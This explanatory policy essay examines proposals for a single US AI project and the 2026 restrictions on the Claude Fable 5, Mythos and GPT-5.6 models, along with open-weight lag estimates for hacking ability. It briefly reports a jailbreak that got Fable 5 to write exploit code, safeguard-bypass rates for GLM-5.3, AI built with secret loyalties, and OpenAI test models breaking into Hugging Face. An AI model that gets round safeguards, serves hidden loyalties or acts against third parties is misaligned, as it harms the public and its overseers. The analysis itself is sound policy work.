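Security is one of the main arguments for a single project. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, and other states might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew larger than the separate projects combined, it could have more people and buildings to protect. Forethought thinks one project would probably do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to steal from it and would have a stronger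 motive to do so. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies without merging them.

A merger would also end the race between American companies, which gives each a reason to cut corners on safety. This benefit may be smaller than it sounds, because teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could slow several companies at once without a merger. Rivals also do some good by scrutinising each other's systems and publishing safety research to look responsible.

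The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's chips could speed up American development. The United States might then have a wide enough lead to slow down later, when AI becomes most dangerous.

But China could respond by pooling its own resources, and a centralised American project might become slow and bureaucratic. A government that had justified the project as necessary to win a race would also find it politically difficult to pause. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would intensify the race. Bostrom expects foreign rivals to have more reason to build their own AGI if they have no stake in the American one. Chessen and Martell say China is very good at building the power stations and data centres that a race would require.

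A project run jointly by several governments might avoid some of this. Forethought explored that option in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), but published it as unfinished work it did not plan to continue.

Forethought opposes a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing companies want to sell better AI to more people at lower prices, but a monopoly has much less reason to. Everyone outside the project would then have weaker AI and be less able to resist whoever controlled it. By this reasoning, keeping advanced AI from the public, the supposed benefit of state control, is part of the danger.

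The extreme case is a coup. Seizing a country normally requires many people to cooperate, including soldiers, police and officials, and any of them can refuse. Bostrom notes that AGI could automate policing, propaganda, intelligence analysis and military work. A small group with the only advanced system would then need far fewer people to cooperate.

Someone might also build a secret loyalty into the AI, so that it served a particular person while appearing to work normally. Forethought thinks this would be easier to hide in a single project, because fewer independent experts could expose it. If several companies were developing advanced AI, a plotter would also face rivals with similar systems.

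Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion from the fear of a coup. He worries about chief executives with private superintelligences and trusts courts, elections and constitutional limits more than company boards. He points out that the US military could already seize power but does not, partly because generals refuse illegal orders.

That is a good argument against leaving superintelligence to a single company. It is weaker as a defence of a government monopoly, because it relies on the people doing the work to refuse illegal orders. If AI replaces most of them, the government loses one of the main checks Aschenbrenner is counting on. The Manhattan Project is not a reassuring precedent either, since Harry Truman did not learn of it while he was vice president. Aschenbrenner agrees that an AI project should not repeat this and suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials.

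How someone weighs all this depends a lot on which danger they consider most likely. Researchers at Forethought put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many people in the field do. Someone with a higher estimate might accept more concentrated power in return for a better chance to slow down. They might also accept it if only a single project could keep the weights safe. The researchers doubt this but say they are not security experts.

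Forethought also describes a more limited kind of single project. It would only train and test the most expensive models, and would have to share versions close to the frontier with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. This would reduce the concentration of power, although a government could later go back on the arrangement. The public would also get nearly the best AI available, so the project would do little to keep dangerous abilities out of public hands.

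## What happened when Washington restricted AI models in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government took a frontier model off the market without merging the leading AI companies or owning any of them. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three days after it went on sale, and the public lost access for 19 days. Later that month OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, and the public waited 13 days. Both delays were short, which counts against the view that the state will keep such models for itself.

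### Anthropic withholds Mythos

A company made the first decision to withhold a model. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

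Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It called the programme Project Glasswing and promised up to $100 million of free usage. The partners were supposed to repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic expected attackers to have one fairly soon, so it was trying to give the partners time for repairs rather than keep the abilities secret for good.

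The White House wanted Anthropic to expand access to Mythos more slowly than the company planned. When Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations, for roughly 120 in total, officials objected over security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that it had enough computing power, Axios reported on 1 May in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The programme still grew, eventually reaching 150 organisations, according to Forrest (2026) in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*.

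### An order that disclaims licensing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after his administration had argued for weeks about how strict the order's testing programme should be. Officials had reportedly planned to ask for 90 days with each new model but settled for 30 after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

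The order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary process that works roughly like this:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of hacking ability, whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
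3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order sets no date for public release. In its text, the 30 days come before the partners get the model, though some summaries, including Chatham House's, describe them as a wait before general release. If the government used all 30 days and the partners then had exclusive access for two weeks, the public would wait about six weeks.

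The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test major new models before and after release. But these agreements did not cover every leading developer, and the new process might not either. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that companies could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find problems.

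The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI. But the disclaimer applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers, so the order did not stop the Commerce Department from using export law against Anthropic ten days later. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, calls this a "stark contradiction". It was certainly a contradiction in policy, though probably not in law.

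### Three days on sale

On 9 June Anthropic released one model under two names. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that blocked requests that looked like hacking. Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 model could answer the blocked requests. The arrangement resembled the two-tier GPS signal of the 1990s, but a company designed it rather than the government.

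A jailbreak is a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic expected people to find some for Fable 5, so it set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It reasoned that a small breach would usually let through only requests of this kind.

Researchers at Amazon soon got past the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

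At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick.

### How a ban on foreigners became a shutdown

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, but did not order the company to switch anything off. The requirement covered a customer in Berlin, a German engineer working in Chicago and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter took effect immediately and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to a copy of a Reuters story on the security news site teiss.

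Because the rule depended on nationality rather than location, blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so the only safe way to obey was to disable both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions.

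*Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that officials wanted all along to block Fable 5 for everyone, Americans included, and knew that an export rule would do it. The official who spoke to Axios partly supports this, saying that the administration had first sought a pause and that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government's national security systems were more secure. Neither aim concerns only foreigners. But the official's account doesn't prove that the administration knew Anthropic would have to cut off everyone, and Lutnick gave a foreign threat as his reason. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models.

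Whatever officials intended, the export rule worked as a domestic ban. It could do so only because Anthropic had not released the weights.

### The legal authority

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter", which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for something that did not previously require one. The department has often sent such letters to American firms selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, nobody had used one this broadly before, against every foreign national in the world.

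Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

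Mayer Brown's lawyers see several problems with applying these powers to Fable 5:

- The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item. An abandoned Biden-era rule covered only weights.
- Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet and never receive a copy. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that remote access to software is not an export. A bill before Congress would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked this power.
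- The military intelligence rule names particular countries, but the letter applied worldwide.

The firm does grant that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for fearing misuse by foreign intelligence.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether he had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies, whether other public models had the same abilities, and who would decide when access could return. A month later Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one for the kind of letter the department had sent,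 according to S&P Global (2026).

A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The case was still pending on 30 June, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls. The government had also backed down before a final ruling in the H-bomb and encryption cases.

### Was the shutdown justified?

Anthropic argued that the Amazon technique had not provided any special capability. In the company's tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one demonstration attack. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

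These tests are good evidence that the jailbreak was not an emergency, though Anthropic ran them and had a product to defend. They are weaker evidence about future jailbreaks. Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as Mythos, and Anthropic said that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour, so an official who had just learned of a small breach could reasonably worry about a larger one.

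The better case for the shutdown is that the government needed time to secure its own systems. The June order had given agencies 30 days, until 2 July, to put cyber defence first. On 12 June an official said the necessary work might take a few weeks. The controls ended on 30 June, so the dates fit this explanation. A short delay also does much less harm than a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid.

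But federal networks probably didn't become much safer in 18 days, since the order only told agencies to prioritise the work. The directive also took Mythos 5 away from the partners who were using it for defence. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, argued in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that defenders need models to do exactly what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do.

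Officials also blamed Anthropic's behaviour. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's unwillingness to address the problem had damaged trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic said that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Both complaints could be true, and both result from the lack of an agreed test for how serious a jailbreak is.

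### The models come back

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. This returned Mythos 5 to a few users, but he made no exemption for Fable 5, which stayed off the market even though it was more heavily guarded.

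The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also made the product slightly worse for customers by blocking more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, the department's own testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, the lack of the new classifier doesn't by itself explain why the ban was necessary.

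Anthropic also promised that, for future models, it would give officials early access to the models and their safeguards, lend them technical staff and computing power, and tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after the company agreed, among other conditions, to find and fix security risks proactively. The government therefore gained commitments that the voluntary order had not given it.

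### The GPT-5.6 case

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked it to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its release. A source said the government made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities.

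OpenAI's results partly support that comparison. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much output. In trials on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, however, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

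OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June and argued in the same announcement that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. Over the next two weeks, CAISI tested the models and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Chief executive Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

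A source confirmed on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported this on 8 July, a White House official denied it and said that companies decide the timing and scope of their releases, and that the government neither requires nor grants permission. OpenAI said that it had received a green light. The official was probably right about the law, but in practice OpenAI did something very close to asking permission. It had planned an open launch, delayed it because officials asked, and went ahead once they were satisfied.

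Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) dates the public release to 9 July. The waits compare as follows:

| Model | Who restricted it | Restriction began | Restriction ended | How long the public waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April | No public release | 63 days until Fable 5, a public model of the same class |
| Claude Fable 5 | Commerce Department | 12 June | 1 July | 19 days, after 3 days on sale |
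| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic, then also the Commerce Department | 9 June | 26 June for some US partners | Never on public sale |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | 26 June | 9 July | 13 days |

Anthropic's own decision therefore delayed public access for more than three times as long as the government's order did. These delays may not have kept the abilities themselves from the public, because other models may have offered them in the meantime.

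### A rulebook nobody can read

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and presented it on 4 August at a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The companies agreed to it, but officials decided not to publish it.

Nolan (2026) reported the framework's contents in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The framework covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but a source familiar with the briefing said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "a risk to national security" was clearly defined. Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, as close to launch-ready as possible. Several officials, rather than a single agency, would run the review. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, including the Chinese ones that worry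 Washington most.

One reported provision goes further than the June order. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs access, and the developer's employees would face limits on using it. If the report is accurate, the government would be restricting internal deployment for the first time, though only for a month and only when a company volunteers. Developers could still use a model internally for any length of time before submitting it.

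Critics with different politics disliked the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, complained that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the free-market think tank R Street expected something more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Smaller developers worried that customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the large companies.

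The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress critique, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Public releases continued under it. On 1 September Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access, in which it checks security professionals who apply for models with fewer blocks, including Mythos 5.1.

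Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, dates the release of Fable 5.2 to 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model is available to individual subscribers and businesses, and costs developers 20% less than Fable 5.1. Because the framework is secret, customers can't easily tell whether officials reviewed a model before it went on sale.

### Licensing without a licence

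The Center for American Progress argues that the order, the export controls, the GPT-5.6 request and the secret framework together form a licensing system that Congress never authorised. The best evidence for this is officials' statements. In June, one official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. In July, a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they did not.

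A voluntary scheme can also pressure companies without threats. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden point out that a developer that stays out might find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to federal cybersecurity resources.

The Center's main fear is favouritism. It imagines a president giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not its Democratic counterpart, or delaying one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family has invested. These cases are hypothetical, but secret criteria would make such favouritism hard to detect.

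Anthropic's treatment is ambiguous evidence of favouritism. The company was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk, so a grudge is a plausible motive. But officials say they asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back and only OpenAI agreed, which could explain why only Anthropic received an order. The Center itself accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

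Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, is more worried about unpredictability. Within 18 days, Lutnick banned foreign access to two models, let some American partners use one of them, and removed the restrictions on both. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos, which the EU lost days later. Shutting out allied governments and their AI safety institutes also means fewer experts can study a dangerous model before a crisis. Chatham House adds that blocking a model just before release does not slow the development of the next one.

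Not all of these criticisms are objections to government control itself. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear process set out in law, and the Center wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. They object to officials improvising the rules in private. But some improvisation is hard to avoid when officials need to stop a dangerous release at short notice, because no statute can list in advance every ability a new model might have.

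### What Congress might allow

By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had made three major AI proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

Democratic Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model but would not set binding federal safety standards. Trahan wants a civilian agency to do this work publicly, instead of the national security agencies that dominate the current process. Without such standards, companies might still struggle to predict which models the regulator would block.

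Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. If officials did nothing, a model like Fable 5 would stay off the market, whereas in June 2026 Anthropic could sell Fable 5 until the government acted.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, could restrict development as well as release. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as OpenAI's test models did when they broke into Hugging Face. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, while Anthropic took seven months to go from announcing Mythos Preview to selling Fable 5.2.

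## Does holding back a model keep its abilities from the public?

Holding back a model keeps its abilities from the public only while no comparable model is on sale elsewhere or free to download. If there is one, an attacker can use it to find the same flaw in a hospital's software. How long an ability stays out of reach therefore depends partly on what other AI developers release.

### How a withheld ability gets out

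When a company holds back a model, the public often gets similar abilities soonest from a rival in the same country. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, the two models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen since it began testing. This suggests that Anthropic was not far ahead, though it doesn't show that the models were equal. By October the leading companies were nearly level. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index of ability, while newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place.

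Open-weight models usually arrive later, but nobody can withdraw them once they are released. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic examined GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. They concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could build complete cyberattacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has an interest in making the release of GLM-5.3 look reckless. But CAISI, the US government's testing centre, rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

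This happened sooner than some close observers expected. In late June, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* that open models would reach Mythos's level "within a year or so".

Developers can also catch up through distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training their own model to give similar answers. They don't need the stronger model's weights to do this. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suspected an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, was an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment, and the suspicion remains unproven.

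Withholding a model does hinder distillation, because outsiders can't collect answers from a model they can't use. Safeguards may also hinder it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3, another Chinese model, is weak at hacking. Perhaps the American models refuse most hacking requests, which would leave few good answers to copy.

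Theft of a model's weights would immediately defeat a restriction on it, but the public would not necessarily get access. A spy agency that stole a model would have good reasons to keep it secret. The restriction would then keep the model from the public but not from the people it was meant to stop.

Finally, training a model to a given level of ability takes less computation over time. According to the model data accompanying *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), training GPT-5 took roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released less than six months later, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth as many, and scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index (148 against 150). Epoch marks its GPT-5 figure as speculative, so the ratio is rough. Running a model of a given ability also takes less hardware over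 time. Epoch's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by counting the days from when a closed model first reached a given score to when an open-weight model that matches it comes out. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that its score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which had been out for 64 days. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

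CAISI (2026) got a much longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model it tested in April. It borrowed a method from school examinations, where a student's result depends on both the student's ability and the difficulty of the questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, then:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from results covering 16 benchmarks and 35 models. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and every extra 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93% of the time if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves it half the time. The closest match for DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

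Other researchers have looked specifically at hacking. AISI used 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. The main simulation is a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) combined hacking benchmarks into a single index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Measured by | When | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
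|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Average of leading models | General | About 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | Average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on the network |
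| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Developers can tune a model for a public benchmark, and the benchmark's questions can end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models that were about two months old. CAISI, which included private tests and chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, found a gap of about eight months.

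A model can also match another's overall score and still lack one of its abilities. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious result is "arbitrary code execution", which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack once in ten attempts. Four closed models on public sale had already completed it, the best in seven attempts out of ten.

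Nor does a short lag mean that an open model is close to the best closed one. In June GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the closed leader, Fable 5, already scored 60, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

For hacking, the best-supported estimate of the gap is four to seven months. The gap seems to have narrowed, since AISI had measured six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. However, Epoch's October figure is near the top of the newer range. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict how fast open models will reproduce a jump as large as the one in April.

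### Why Chinese companies give their models away

China regulates public AI services fairly strictly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, make a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China responsible for the content the AI generates. If the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

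But these rules mostly cover the service and its content, so a model that avoids politically sensitive topics may still be good at breaking into networks. The rules also exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore run a closely supervised chatbot at home and publish the model's weights for people abroad, who can change how the model behaves.

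Publishing weights also has commercial and political benefits. RUSI points out that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's open Qwen models, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. RUSI thinks American restrictions make these models more appealing, since a US government order can't suddenly cut off a foreign customer who has downloaded one.

Giving away weights hasn't put investors off. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and $65 billion by mid-July, on 2025 revenue of only $105 million, according to CAISI's full report on GLM-5.2.

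A shortage of chips may be another reason Chinese companies let people download their models. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A Chinese company might struggle to serve customers worldwide from its own data centres, but anyone who downloads its model supplies their own computers. The shortage probably also helps explain why Chinese models remain behind.

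Open-weight models also come from the United States. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. By Raschka's measure, the model was about six months behind the closed frontier. A government that wanted to stop open-weight releases would have to restrain American companies as well as Chinese ones.

### How long does the public wait?

A simple model makes the effect of a restriction easier to estimate. Let R be how long a restriction lasts and E how long it takes for an equivalent model to reach the public from somewhere else. The public waits for whichever is shorter:

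W = min(R, E)

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 for 19 days. The shortest lag in the table, Raschka's 64 days, is more than three times as long, so an open-weight model was unlikely to catch up before the restriction ended, and W was 19 days. For the trick that had alarmed officials, however, W was probably zero, because Anthropic found that models already on sale could do the same thing.

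The result is different for GPT-5.6. The public waited 13 days for it, but Fable 5 became available again on the fifth day of that wait. If the two models are close enough to count as equivalent, the White House's request delayed public access to that level of ability by only five days.

The answer for Mythos Preview depends on what someone wanted it for. Anthropic never released it, so R has no end date and the answer depends only on E. An ordinary programmer could use GPT-5.5 after 16 days and Fable 5 after 63. But both had safeguards against hacking, so an attacker who couldn't get past them had to wait about five months for GLM-5.3. Epoch's figures leave some doubt about whether GLM-5.3 fully caught up, since six to seven months before mid-October is mid-March to mid-April, possibly just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

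Suppose Washington held back a model for a year, but a Chinese company published an equivalent after six months. The public would wait six months, and for the rest of the year the restriction would only stop an American company from selling something that people could already get.

If other countries hold their models back for a time r after they are ready, the formula becomes W = min(R, E + r). For example, if China also agreed to hold its equivalent back for a year, E + r would be 18 months and the American restriction would last its full term.

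| Restriction | R | E + r | Public waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, as it happened | 19 days | At least 64 days | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6, if Fable 5 is equivalent | 13 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| One year, United States alone | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| One year, with China | 12 months | 6 + 12 months | 12 months |
| One year, with China, but a third country publishes after 9 months | 12 months | 9 months | 9 months |

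Coordination would not have lengthened the wait for Fable 5, because that restriction ended long before a Chinese equivalent was likely. Coordination matters only when governments want to hold a model back for longer than rivals need to catch up. Any agreement has to include every country with a capable developer, which gets harder as training gets cheaper.

Mowshowitz did a similar calculation for the companies' commercial lead. He estimated that American models were about nine months ahead of Chinese ones, so delaying each American release by two months would leave customers with a seven-month lead. He thought this was tolerable but much longer delays would be dangerous. The commentator Andrew Curran, whom he quotes, expected Washington to respond to a shrinking lead by restricting Chinese models. Mowshowitz thought a ban could stop most commercial use in the United States, but not a determined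 person who runs the model at home or rents a server in China.

The model treats E as fixed, but a restriction can change it. Withholding an AI model may lengthen E because rivals can't copy its outputs, but may shorten E over time if foreign customers move their spending to those rivals.

### What is a delay worth?

Chatham House's experts argue that tighter restrictions won't fully prevent valuable technology from spreading, and the lag measurements support this. The usual reply is that restrictions are meant to delay the spread, not prevent it. AISI describes the lag as "preparation time" for defenders, and Project Glasswing was meant to give them such time. OpenAI gave a similar reason for releasing GPT-2 in stages in 2019, saying that people needed time to assess what such models could do.

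Whether that time is useful depends on what defenders do with it. According to Fasano and colleagues, the organisations in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived. This shows that they used the delay, but not how much safer they were by the end of it, because somebody still has to confirm each flaw, write a repair and get users to install it. AI has made finding flaws much faster than these later steps, which is why so many of Mythos's findings in open-source software were still waiting for a human check.

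The wider evidence is mixed. Public disclosures of software flaws jumped after Mythos appeared, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In October, so many critical flaws were disclosed at once that people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) saw the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, because more people and money were going into repairs. But he also expected the number of new flaws to take a long time to level off.

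A repair can help attackers if it reaches the public code before it reaches users. Firefox's developers publish a fix in the browser's source code, and users receive it later in an update. In between, anyone can study the change to work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, had GLM-5.3 do this for six Firefox releases. It produced a working attack for each release, at a cost of roughly $1,000 apiece, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. Finding flaws sooner is much less useful if updates don't also reach people sooner.

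This makes the length of a delay important. Microsoft normally issues Windows security fixes once a month, so a 19-day restriction might not cover a single round of fixes, while a five-month one would cover several. How long a delay needs to be also depends on who needs protecting. A browser company can update hundreds of millions of users within days, but a hospital may have old equipment that it can't easily take offline.

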